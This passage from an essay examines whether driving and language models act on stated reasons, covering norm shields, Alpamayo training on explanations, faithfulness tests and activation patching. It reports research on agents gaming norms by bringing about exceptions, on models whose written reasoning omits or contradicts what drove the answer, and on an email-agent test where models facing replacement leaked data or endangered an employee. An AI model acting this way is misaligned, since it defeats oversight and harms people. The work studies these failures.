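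*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) describes a version Neufeld later developed that affects learning directly. This version uses the labels on each state to determine whether the agent has broken a norm and reports the violation to the agent, which learns a policy that puts compliance ahead of its ordinary reward. This changes the policy itself, which a filter on the agent's actions need not do.

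Alcaraz's pipeline, π-NoCCHIO, combines this approach with advisers that supply the arguments of different stakeholders. A symbolic program uses those arguments to decide whether a norm applies in the current context. One argument can create an exception to a norm, and another can cancel that exception so that the norm applies again. The reasons mainly determine which norms apply, and reinforcement learning then trains the agent to follow those norms. Because writing the arguments by hand would be laborious, Alcaraz also developed an algorithm to extract them automatically.

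Alcaraz also studies "norm avoidance", in which an agent games its norms, for example by creating the conditions for an exception. Under Britain's exception for slow cycles, a car could follow a cyclist riding at 17 km/h so closely that the cyclist slowed to 16, which could bring the exception into effect. The reasoning system would then have only true facts and would correctly conclude that the line no longer forbids crossing. A designer who anticipated this could prevent it with a rule that excludes exceptions the car has brought about itself.

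### Why the policy may still not respond to reasons

Suppose a policy gives each action a score Q(s, a) for how well it serves the delivery, and the shield leaves a set of actions S. The robot then chooses

a = argmax<sub>a ∈ S</sub> Q(s, a),

which is the permitted action with the highest score. The reasons affect S but not Q, so they can't influence the choice among the actions that remain, such as following the cyclist at 10 metres or at 40.

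Dargasz's test with the blocked left bridge shows that a policy may learn little from such a restriction. A delivery network trained without the shield kept trying to cross that bridge once the shield was in place, and delivered none of its 1,000 packages. When Dargasz trained the network with the shield, it learned to use the right bridge, as if it were taking account of the person on the left one. But when that person moved to the right bridge, the network still headed there. It had learned which route used to be open, but not to keep away from people.

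This may not matter if the whole system behaves well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to systems, not to individual networks. A working shield changes the robot's behaviour when someone steps onto the bridge. A shield is also easier to trust than a network that may not have learned the rule, if the rule is a prohibition that sensors can check reliably.

The policy matters more when the shield fails or no rule covers the situation. In the 438 runs where the shield missed the danger, the delivery network took its usual route and pushed the person off. If the rules were incomplete, a driving policy that had learned to leave cyclists enough room might still do so, but one that only had its unsafe actions blocked might not.

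In GRACE, the Decision-Making Module can receive reasons before it chooses, so it has a chance to respond to them. But if the module didn't use them, its behavior could look just as good from outside, as long as the Guard caught its bad proposals. To find out whether the module responds to reasons, developers would have to record its proposals before the Guard checks them.

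## Does training a model on stated reasons change what it does?

Developers can train a model on written reasons in two ways. They can train it to write a reason before it acts, so that a driving model writes "slow down for the cyclist" and then plans its path. Or they can train it on material that explains how to behave and why, so that it later applies the guidance without being given it. Both methods have changed what models do. The gains in driving are modest, and the clearest evidence that the reasons themselves matter comes from language models.

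### How a recorded drive gets its explanation

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe *Alpamayo-R1*, a vision-language-action model from NVIDIA that writes a short explanation and then plans about 6 seconds of driving. They say the explanations in earlier driving datasets are often vague ("be cautious"), mention irrelevant background such as sunny weather, or cite events that had not yet happened when the driver acted. Their dataset, Chain of Causation, has 700,000 video segments. Each explanation links at most one decision about speed and one about steering, both from a fixed list, to the facts that led to them.

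Human annotators first watch the 2 seconds before a key moment, which is usually about half a second before the car changes its behaviour, and mark the objects, signals and road markings that might matter. They then watch the next 6 seconds and discard the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe. Otherwise, they choose the decision from the list and write an explanation that cites only what they have already marked, plus any applicable route instructions or traffic rules.

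People label only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, models such as GPT-5 receive the video and the car's actual path, and write the explanation in a similar sequence. GPT-5 also graded the results, using true-or-false questions about the decision and its causes. It scored these explanations 132.8% higher on cause and effect than free-form ones. A model may give higher grades to explanations like its own, although GPT-5's grades agreed with human ones 92% of the time.

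This procedure would miss much of what matters in the cyclist case. A two-second clip can't show that the car has been following closely for 24 seconds. The filter for illegal driving would probably remove any clip in which the driver crossed a double solid line to overtake, so the model would not be trained on any case where another reason outweighed the reason not to cross. The explanations also include only the facts that led to the decision, so if the driver stays behind because of the line, the cyclist's discomfort goes unrecorded, much as defeated reasons do in Horty's logic.

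### The objection to explanations written afterwards

Suryana and colleagues had this model in mind when they objected that training on explanations written after the fact is no evidence that a model's stated reasoning influences its actions. Another weakness of the annotations is that an explanation of what a driver did does not necessarily justify it. If a driver stays behind a cyclist out of habit, an annotator who sees the double line will write that the line forbids overtaking, which is a good reason but was not the driver's motive. If another driver follows at 10 metres out of impatience, the annotator still has to find an explanation in the scene. The filter removes dangerous and illegal driving, but not driving that is merely inconsiderate.

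The two-stage procedure stops annotators from citing events that the driver could not have seen, but they can still choose, among the facts they marked, the ones that fit what the driver went on to do. If the same 2 seconds could end with the driver either staying behind a slow cyclist or overtaking, the annotator would cite the traffic in the first case and the cyclist's speed in the second. Neither explanation would show how the two reasons compare. A better source of reasons would be annotators who watch only the first 2 seconds and say what the driver should do before they find out what happened.

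NVIDIA's newest model, Alpamayo 2 Super, can write such annotations itself. By default, NVIDIA gives it the path the car went on to drive. If a recording doesn't include that path, the published code has the model predict one and then explain it as if a car had driven it. These explanations justify whatever path the model predicted, and developers may then use them to train other models.

### Rewarding agreement between the text and the path

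The first round of training on these explanations is imitation. For a scene o, an explanation r and a path a, the model learns to reduce

−log π(r, a | o) = −log π(r | o) − log π(a | o, r).

The first term on the right trains the model to write the annotator's text, and the second trains it to reproduce the driver's path from the scene and that text. The annotator has seen the path, so the text includes the manoeuvre, which helps the model predict the path. But once the text includes "slow down", adding "for the cyclist" may do little to improve the prediction, so this training does much less to make the model use the cause.

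Imitation didn't even ensure that the model carried out the manoeuvre it named. At one stop sign, it wrote that the car should stop and then accelerate, but its path stopped halfway and never resumed. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning. The model produces several pairs of text and path for the same scene, and training makes the pairs that score above the group's average more likely. The score has three parts:

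- A reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the reference explanation.
- A program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The pair earns 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 otherwise.
- The path does better if it is close to the human driver's, avoids collisions and isn't jerky.

The table shows the effect on a small version of the model with half a billion parameters.

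| Training | Average distance from the driver's path | Grade for the text | Agreement of text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for the text | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for the text and agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| All of these and a safety reward | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The second row shows the risk of judging a driving model by its explanations. Rewarding only the text raised the text's grade by 45%, but the car then did what the text described less often than before. Rewarding agreement between the text and the driving as well reversed that decline and brought the car's path closer to the human driver's. However, the agreement score may overstate the improvement, because the researchers seem to have measured agreement the same way they rewarded it.

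The consistency reward answers part of Suryana and colleagues' objection, because it compares the model's text with its own path. But a match doesn't show that the text guided the path. The network can select a manoeuvre from the camera images and then produce both the text and the path from that selection. The program also checks only behaviour, so if the car slows down, "slow for the cyclist" and "slow for the speed bump" earn the same reward. Only the grading model checks the stated cause, and it does so against a reference explanation, so the objection to explanations written afterwards applies again.

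Tests of the released models gave mixed results. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that replacing the text changed the path three to five times as much in Alpamayo 1.5 as in the released R1. Version 1.5 had reinforcement learning, whereas the released R1 had only imitation training, according to Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. But 1.5 also has a newer base model and more training data, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole difference. Manalu and colleagues also found that when 1.5 wrote that it would move left or right, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes.

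### How much the explanations improve driving

To measure what explanations add, the NVIDIA researchers fine-tuned the same small model in three ways. Each version predicted six paths per scene, and the table gives the average distance between the best of the six and the path the human driver took over 6 seconds.

| What the model learned to produce | Ordinary test scenes | Difficult scenes |
|---|---|---|
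| Path only | 0.834 m | 0.994 m |
| Simple manoeuvres, then path | 0.821 m | 0.928 m |
| Explanation, then path | 0.794 m | 0.868 m |

Training on explanations reduced the error by about 5% on ordinary scenes and 13% on difficult ones. Training on the names of the manoeuvres alone achieved a third of the reduction on ordinary scenes and half of it on difficult ones. The rest could come from the stated reasons, from the extra text, which gives the network more computation before it outputs a path, or from both. Training another version on explanations swapped between scenes with the same manoeuvre would help to separate these effects, because the text would still name the right action but give the wrong reason for it.

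In 75 difficult simulated scenarios, the model with explanations left the road in 11% of cases, compared with 17% for the path-only model. The rate of close encounters was 3% with explanations and 4% without, a difference of about one scenario. The car averaged 0.87 km between at-fault incidents with explanations and 0.86 km without.

Song and colleagues found less benefit from explanations. According to a summary by Manalu and colleagues, Song's team trained driving models with and without written reasoning, and the models could plan well without it. Performance fell when the team removed other text inputs. Song and colleagues suggest that the reasoning is a by-product of planning, not a cause of it. Their result and NVIDIA's could both be right if explanations help mainly in unusual scenes, where the other inputs are a poorer guide.

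Results from the later models don't show whether training on explanations changes how a model drives. According to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), the new model has 34 billion parameters and was trained on about 115,000 hours of driving and 3.7 million explanations. On 1,434 difficult samples, its path error was 0.911 metres, half a centimetre less than the much smaller Alpamayo 1.5's. In simulation, it scored 1.50 to Alpamayo 1.5's 1.37, with overlapping margins of error. Size, cameras and data all changed between versions, so even a large gain would not show what the explanations contributed.

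### Rules with and without their reasons

Language-model researchers have come closer to isolating the effect of reasons. In 2024, Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced an early method, deliberative alignment, which trains a model to recall written safety policies and reason from them before it answers.

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a training stage before the model sees any examples of good behaviour. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its developers want it to behave. In a toy experiment, two copies of a small model trained on different documents. The first copy's documents explained a list of cheese preferences by a liking for affordable things, and the second's explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations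 about cheese. The first came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

Recordings of cars that stay behind cyclists are consistent with more than one set of reasons, as are the verdicts used to estimate weights. The cheese experiment suggests that a stated reason can determine which set a model learns from the same behaviour.

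Li and colleagues then compared three versions of a Spec with the same five rules. One had the rules alone, another explained the values behind each rule, and a third divided the rules into detailed subrules to match the length of the version with explanations. They used the same amount of training text for each version. In the test, the model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could try to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The table shows how often the models misused their own safety rules to justify doing harm.

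| Spec | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 20% | 6% |
| Rules with subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Rules with explanations | 2% | 0% |

In one such case, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, a model treated its own deletion as an irreversible action of the kind a rule was meant to prevent. Someone who knew why the rule existed would be less likely to make that mistake. The versions with explanations and with subrules were equally long, so extra text alone can't account for the difference between them. NVIDIA's comparison could not rule out an effect of length. But subrules also helped, and for Qwen3 the two versions differed by only 2 percentage points.

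The wider benefit of the documents depends on how much other training a model gets. Training on both documents and examples reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on examples with written reasoning, in the style of deliberative alignment, reduced it only to 48% and 14%, respectively. However, with up to 80,000 of those examples, Qwen3's rate fell close to zero without any documents.

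In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4. They trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant turned down a chance to act unethically. Harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%, even though the transcripts closely resembled the test. When they trained it on responses in which the assistant also discussed its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. The instructions that produced the discussion may have improved the responses in other ways too, so this comparison is less controlled than the one with three Specs.

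Training on a third set of transcripts worked just as well with a small fraction of the text, even though the user faced the dilemma in these and Claude only gave advice. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. These results depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's counterpart to a Model Spec, the rate was 19%.

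OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a less encouraging result. Researchers trained a model on aligned and misaligned documents from an earlier study by Tice and colleagues. The effects of the misaligned documents tended to disappear after later reasoning training, and the two kinds of document led to similar scores on realistic tests. Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, say the improvements from their documents lasted through reinforcement learning. The documents differed, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but a developer can't assume that a reason learned early will survive later training.

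Anthropic and OpenAI are both still interested in the idea. *Claude's Constitution* gives reasons for most of its guidance because Anthropic wants Claude to understand and ideally agree with them. OpenAI's researchers hope that other versions of this early training will carry over better to realistic situations.

No one appears to have compared training on rules alone with training on rules and reasons in a driving model. One group of cars could learn only that they must not cross a double line, while another could also learn that oncoming drivers rely on the line and that it often marks a stretch with a poor view. The useful test would be a road with a poor view and no line, where the rule doesn't apply but the reason for it does.

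### What an operator can no longer change

A reason learned in training can apply in scenes that nobody foresaw, and it doesn't depend on software to detect and record each relevant fact. It may also add no delay on the road, because the model doesn't have to write the reason out. NVIDIA's model took 99 milliseconds per decision on a test computer, and 70 of those were spent writing the explanation.

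In exchange, the operator can no longer remove or reweight a reason for a single decision only. Suppose a car has learned from thousands of drives to give some weight to its passengers' delay, and a regulator wants that delay excluded whenever the car is near a school. If the delay is an entry in a list of reasons, software can delete it near schools. If the network learned it in training, the operator can only add an instruction to ignore it, which the network may follow fully, partly or not at all. Overwriting the model's explanation has the same limitation, because the new text doesn't remove what the network learned from the other explanations.

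Training on a reason also makes it harder to find out what that reason contributed. Li and colleagues had to train a separate version of each model for every Spec they compared. That is feasible for three documents, but not for every reason that might have affected one overtaking manoeuvre. Training therefore suits reasons that hold almost everywhere better, such as the danger of a close pass. Reasons that vary with the place or the passenger, such as an exception for slow cycles or a missed meeting, are better left as inputs.

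## How can one test that a reason changed the decision?

Suppose a driving model stays behind the cyclist, then overtakes once its input includes the cyclist's discomfort. That result could support any of three claims, each stronger than the one before:

- Adding the reason changed the decision.
- The content of the reason changed the decision, so other text of the same length would not have done so.
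- The decision changed in the direction and by the amount that the reason warrants.

CARE-Drive showed only that adding the text describing the reasons changed the decision, because it did not test other text of the same length. A model can also use a reason's content but give it too much weight, for example by crossing the line on the road because a passenger is two minutes late.

### A test for the cyclist case

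In the earlier example, the cyclist's discomfort (2), the passengers' delay (1) and the car waiting behind (1) together outweighed the solid line (3), so overtaking won by 4 to 3. Suppose again that the car can only overtake or keep following, and that the experimenter makes one change at a time. The table compares a model that responds to the reasons with one that merely overtakes more often when it receives more text.

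| Change | Overtake v. stay | Responsive model | Model that reacts to length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 to 3 | Overtakes | Often overtakes |
| Remove the discomfort | 2 to 3 | Stays | Overtakes slightly less |
| Remove the line | 4 to 0 | Overtakes | Overtakes slightly less |
| Replace the discomfort with an irrelevant record of equal length | 2 to 3 | Stays | No change |
| Reverse a direction: the car behind starts to pull out | 3 to 4 | Stays | No change |
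| Raise the line's weight from 3 to 5 | 4 to 5 | Stays | No change |
| Reorder the records | 4 to 3 | Overtakes | No change |
| Change the scene: the car caught up only 2 seconds ago | 2 to 3 | Stays | No change |

Removing the line should make no difference here, because overtaking was already winning. A model that keeps overtaking may therefore still be responding to the line correctly. To test the line, the experimenter has to start from a case where the line determines the decision. If the discomfort is removed, staying wins by 3 to 2, and removing the line as well should then make the car overtake.

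The table reverses which action the car behind counts in favour of, because that reversal makes sense on a real road. A record in which the cyclist's discomfort favoured following closely would be absurd, and a model might be right to disregard it. The irrelevant record could give the colour of the cyclist's jacket and favour neither action.

Varying the weight in small steps reveals more than changing it once. If the experimenter raises the line's weight from 1 to 7, a responsive model should switch to staying once the weight passes 4. A model that switches only at 6 is using the weight but giving the line too little influence.

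As in training, a tester who changes the scene must run a new simulation so that the record stays accurate. A separate test could leave the record at 24 seconds when the log shows 2 seconds, to see whether the policy checks the record against the log, but the designer must first decide whether it should.

Networks also react to edits that change nothing important. To control for this, Manalu and colleagues, who edited the explanations that driving models write, also reworded each explanation without changing its meaning. They subtracted how far the rewording moved the planned path from how far each edit moved it. A similar control for records would be to rename track 17 as track 23 wherever it appears.

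Structured input makes most of these changes easier, because each one alters a single record or field and software can calculate the expected decision beforehand. Raising a weight from 3 to 5 also leaves the input's length almost the same, whereas strengthening a reason in prose usually adds words.

Deleting a record can still give a misleading result if the policy never received such a short list in training. The experimenter can check for this by keeping the record and setting its weight to zero, which should have the same effect as deleting it.

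### How many runs are enough?

Language models usually choose their output partly at random, so the same input can produce different decisions. If the true rate of overtaking is p, the chance of seeing no overtakes in 30 independent runs is (1 − p)<sup>30</sup>. That chance is about 3% when p is 11%, which puts a rate of 11% just inside the usual 95% confidence interval. A model that never overtook in 30 runs could still overtake about one time in nine. Reducing that upper limit to 1% takes about 370 runs without an overtake, and 0.1% takes about 3,700.

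Comparing two conditions also takes many runs. If their true rates are p<sub>1</sub> and p<sub>2</sub>, the approximate number needed for each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p<sub>1</sub>(1 − p<sub>1</sub>) + p<sub>2</sub>(1 − p<sub>2</sub>)] / (p<sub>1</sub> − p<sub>2</sub>)².

Using 1.96 in the sample-size formula limits false alarms to 5%, and using 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. For rates of 40% and 50%, n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 runs per condition. At that sample size, all eight rows of the table would take 3,080 decisions. With only 30 runs per condition, an experiment can reliably detect only large differences, such as 50% against 18%.

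Making seven comparisons also raises the chance of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent and each had a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95<sup>7</sup>, or about 30%. A stricter threshold for each comparison corrects for this but requires even more runs.

Reordering the records is a different kind of test because the experimenter hopes to see no change. If a model overtakes in 15 of 30 runs both before and after the reordering, the true rates could still differ by 25 percentage points. The experimenter has to decide what difference is small enough to ignore, then do enough runs to rule out a larger one.

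More runs on the same scene don't show what happens on other roads. Suppose a model always overtakes on half of all roads and never on the other half. Thirty runs on one road would give either 30 overtakes or none, and so would 3,000 runs. One run on each of 30 roads would give about 15. With k scenes and m runs on each, the number of independent observations is effectively

km / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

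where ρ measures how similar the decisions within a scene are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If ρ is 0.5, 30 runs on each of 10 scenes are worth about 19 independent observations, not 300. It is therefore better to use many roads with a few runs on each, and to compare the edited and unedited versions of the same road. The same applies to the wording of the reasons, which stayed the same throughout CARE-Drive's second stage.

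### Does a model's written reasoning drive its decision?

A model can respond to a reason without mentioning it, or mention a reason that had no effect, so an inspector can't rely on the model's explanation alone to tell whether a reason changed the decision.

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' explanations can omit what influenced the answer. According to *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026), they biased the prompts by suggesting a wrong answer or reordering the multiple-choice options. The answers shifted, but the written reasoning did not mention the bias. In the same year, Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested whether the answer depended on the written reasoning. They asked for the answer before the reasoning was complete, inserted mistakes, reworded the reasoning, or replaced it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same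 when filler replaces the reasoning, the model didn't need the reasoning to reach it.

Later models that reason at length before answering still have this problem. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models that relied on a hint acknowledged it less than 20% of the time. *RFEval* (2026) altered the reasoning of such models and found widespread mismatches between their reasoning and their answers. A model's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much its answers depended on its reasoning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers sometimes weakened the connection between reasoning and answer.

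*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) sets three conditions for written reasoning to reflect how a model reached its answer. The reasoning must be sufficient to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing it must change the answer. If a passenger's hurry and a cyclist's discomfort both affected a decision, an explanation that cites only the discomfort could meet the first condition but fail the second.

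*Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a further test, which is to change the factor given as decisive in the model's explanation. If the explanation for not overtaking is an oncoming van, the experimenter removes the van and checks whether the model now overtakes. If it does, the explanation has passed one test.

### What happens when researchers edit a driving model's reasoning?

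In *More Than Meets the Eye?*, Song, Huai and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a driving model with different inputs. The text inputs gave the car's speed, recent movements and navigation goal. They scored the versions out of 100 in simulations where the car followed the model's plans.

| Version | Driving score |
|---|---|
| Images, text inputs and written reasoning | 92.4 |
| The same without written reasoning | 92.6 |
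| Text inputs only | 92.5 |
| Images and reasoning without text inputs | 79.2 |
| First version, with a decision from another scene inserted into its reasoning | 92.2 |

The model drove just as well without reasoning, and even when its reasoning contained an incompatible decision. But a version that couldn't see the road also scored 92.5, so the test scenes seem to have rewarded the car mostly for continuing as before. A scene where the car has to overtake a vehicle it has followed steadily for 24 seconds would be a better test, because the car's recent movements would be a poor guide to what it should do next.

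The result of their other test is harder to dismiss. They mirrored the sideways part of the car's recent path in the text inputs, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. The planned manoeuvre also reversed, but the model's reasoning still supported the original direction. The researchers found this contradiction in every output they inspected.

Manalu and colleagues edited the reasoning of four existing models. The table shows how much the planned path changed on average, beyond the change from rewording alone. For scale, the last column shows the change when the researchers blanked the cameras.

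| Model | Reasoning deleted | Decision rewritten | Cameras blanked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.45 m | 0.20 m | 2.37 m |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | 2.41 m |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 3.24 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 3.28 m |

Removing the text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. In this they resemble the model in the cyclist test that reacts to length. Changing the meaning did affect Alpamayo 1.5, but far less than removing its camera input.

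Agreement between a model's words and its actions was a poor sign that the actions depended on the words. AutoVLA steered to the side it had named in 187 of 202 scenes, yet inserting a decision from another scene moved its path only about a centimetre more than rewording the text did. Alpamayo 1.5 depended most on its text but steered to the named side less than half the time.

A model that reacts only slightly to an edited reason may be working correctly. If an experimenter changes "stop for the pedestrian" to "the path is clear" while the pedestrian is still in the image, a safe model should ignore the edit. A fairer test would use edits to reasons that the camera can't check, such as a local law or a passenger's hurry.

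Manalu and colleagues also erased objects from the camera images. The models stopped mentioning the missing objects, but their paths did not always follow the revised reasoning.

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with questions about what was influencing the car and what would happen if the scene changed. The best model answered 70.6% correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation (−0.1) with how closely the models' paths matched recorded driving, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about −0.6 to 0.5.

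Chembu and colleagues also gave Alpamayo 1.5 contradictory explanations, and its path did not change. This seems to conflict with the 0.64 metres that Manalu and colleagues measured, but they used 349 scenes and Chembu and colleagues used only one.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to detect inconsistencies between the scene, each step of a driving model's reasoning and its path, and rewarded the driving model for avoiding them. On German roads, 61.4% of its outputs were fully consistent, compared with 43.4% for a model rewarded only for accurate paths. Its average path error was slightly higher, at 4.32 metres instead of 4.17.

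They then edited hazards, including falling cyclists, into 66 driving scenes. Their model recognised the hazard and responded appropriately in 7.6% of cases, against 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. That is about five scenes against three, so the 1.6-fold improvement they report could easily be chance. In one scene with a cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

Foutter and colleagues recognise that even a fully consistent explanation may have played no part in choosing the path.

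### Looking inside the network

Activation patching tests whether a particular part of a network carries the information that changes a decision. Suppose a model overtakes when its input includes the discomfort record (input A) and stays behind when an irrelevant record replaces it (input B). The experimenter takes these steps:

1. Run the model on A and save its activations, the numbers that each layer computes.
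2. Run it on B and note how strongly it favours overtaking.
3. Run it on B again, but replace the activations at one layer and position with those saved from A.

The effect of that location is

M(B with activations from A) − M(B),

where M could be the log-odds of overtaking. If the replacement makes the car overtake, the location carries information that can change the decision. Records of equal length help here too, because each position in A then has a counterpart in B.

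In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) tested two models that control robot arms, π<sub>0.5</sub> and GR00T N1.7, by changing their written instructions in five ways. These included swapping in synonyms, reversing directions such as "left", naming objects that weren't there and deleting the whole instruction. Both models reacted strongly to reversed directions and missing instructions, but comparatively little to instructions that named absent objects. A driving model with the same weakness might respond to the word "left" but barely change its behaviour when the record concerned a cyclist who was no longer there.

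Exact patching requires a separate run for every location, so researchers often estimate the effects from gradients instead. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the correlation between the two methods was 0.95 for GR00T N1.7 but only 0.09 for π<sub>0.5</sub>, so gradient estimates that work on one network can fail on another.

Patching the wrong place can also make an important input look irrelevant. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) studied how vision-language models handle conflicts between images and text. The usual practice of patching only the last token failed because visual information is spread across many image tokens. Patching the whole sequence gave very different results. Because patching mixes activations from two inputs, it may put the network into a state that no real scene would produce.

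To test whether the model responds to the line's weight, an experimenter could save activations from a run with a weight of 5 and insert them into a run with a weight of 3. The car should then stay behind, as it would if the record had changed. Outside researchers can't run this test on GPT-4.1 or other closed models because they have no access to the activations. Even if this patch succeeds, it shows only that information influenced the output. Wulff and Cangelosi measured how far each change moved the robot from its recorded action, and they note that this cannot show whether the model interpreted the instruction correctly.

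### Can behaviour show that a system acts for a reason?

Some philosophers would say that even a perfect score on these tests doesn't show that the car acts for a reason. Donald Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope. This wish unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. The wish causes him to let go and would, in his own eyes, justify letting go, but he doesn't let go for that reason. Similarly, the discomfort record might cause the car to overtake through an accidental association in the network.

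The objection is clearer with a lookup table, which could in principle store the right decision for every possible set of records and road conditions. The table would pass every test because its output would change exactly when it should, but few people would say that it understood or acted on reasons.

The reply is that tracking requires only that the system's behaviour depend on the relevant reasons in the right way, and the lookup table does this without motives. An oncoming driver needs the car not to overtake when that would be dangerous, however the car reaches that decision. Suryana and colleagues likewise present their results only as behavioural evidence of tracking.

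This reply gives a convincing account of what control requires, but it makes the condition harder to verify. The decision must depend on the reason in the right way even on untested roads, and two networks that agree on every tested road can differ on the next one. Evidence from inside the network can help predict those differences. Accidental associations should also tend to fail the more demanding tests, because their effect is unlikely to reverse when the car behind pulls out, or to switch the decision at the right weight.

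An agent with an explicit reason theory, such as the robot Dargasz built, provides another kind of evidence because an inspector can read its rules. However, reading the rules does not show whether the agent's networks will carry them out correctly.

The objection has more force when we ask whether the car deserves praise or blame. A person who does the right thing for a selfish reason deserves less credit than one who does it out of concern for others, even if both would act the same way in every testable case. But a regulator deciding whether to allow a car on the road doesn't have to settle whether the car deserves credit.
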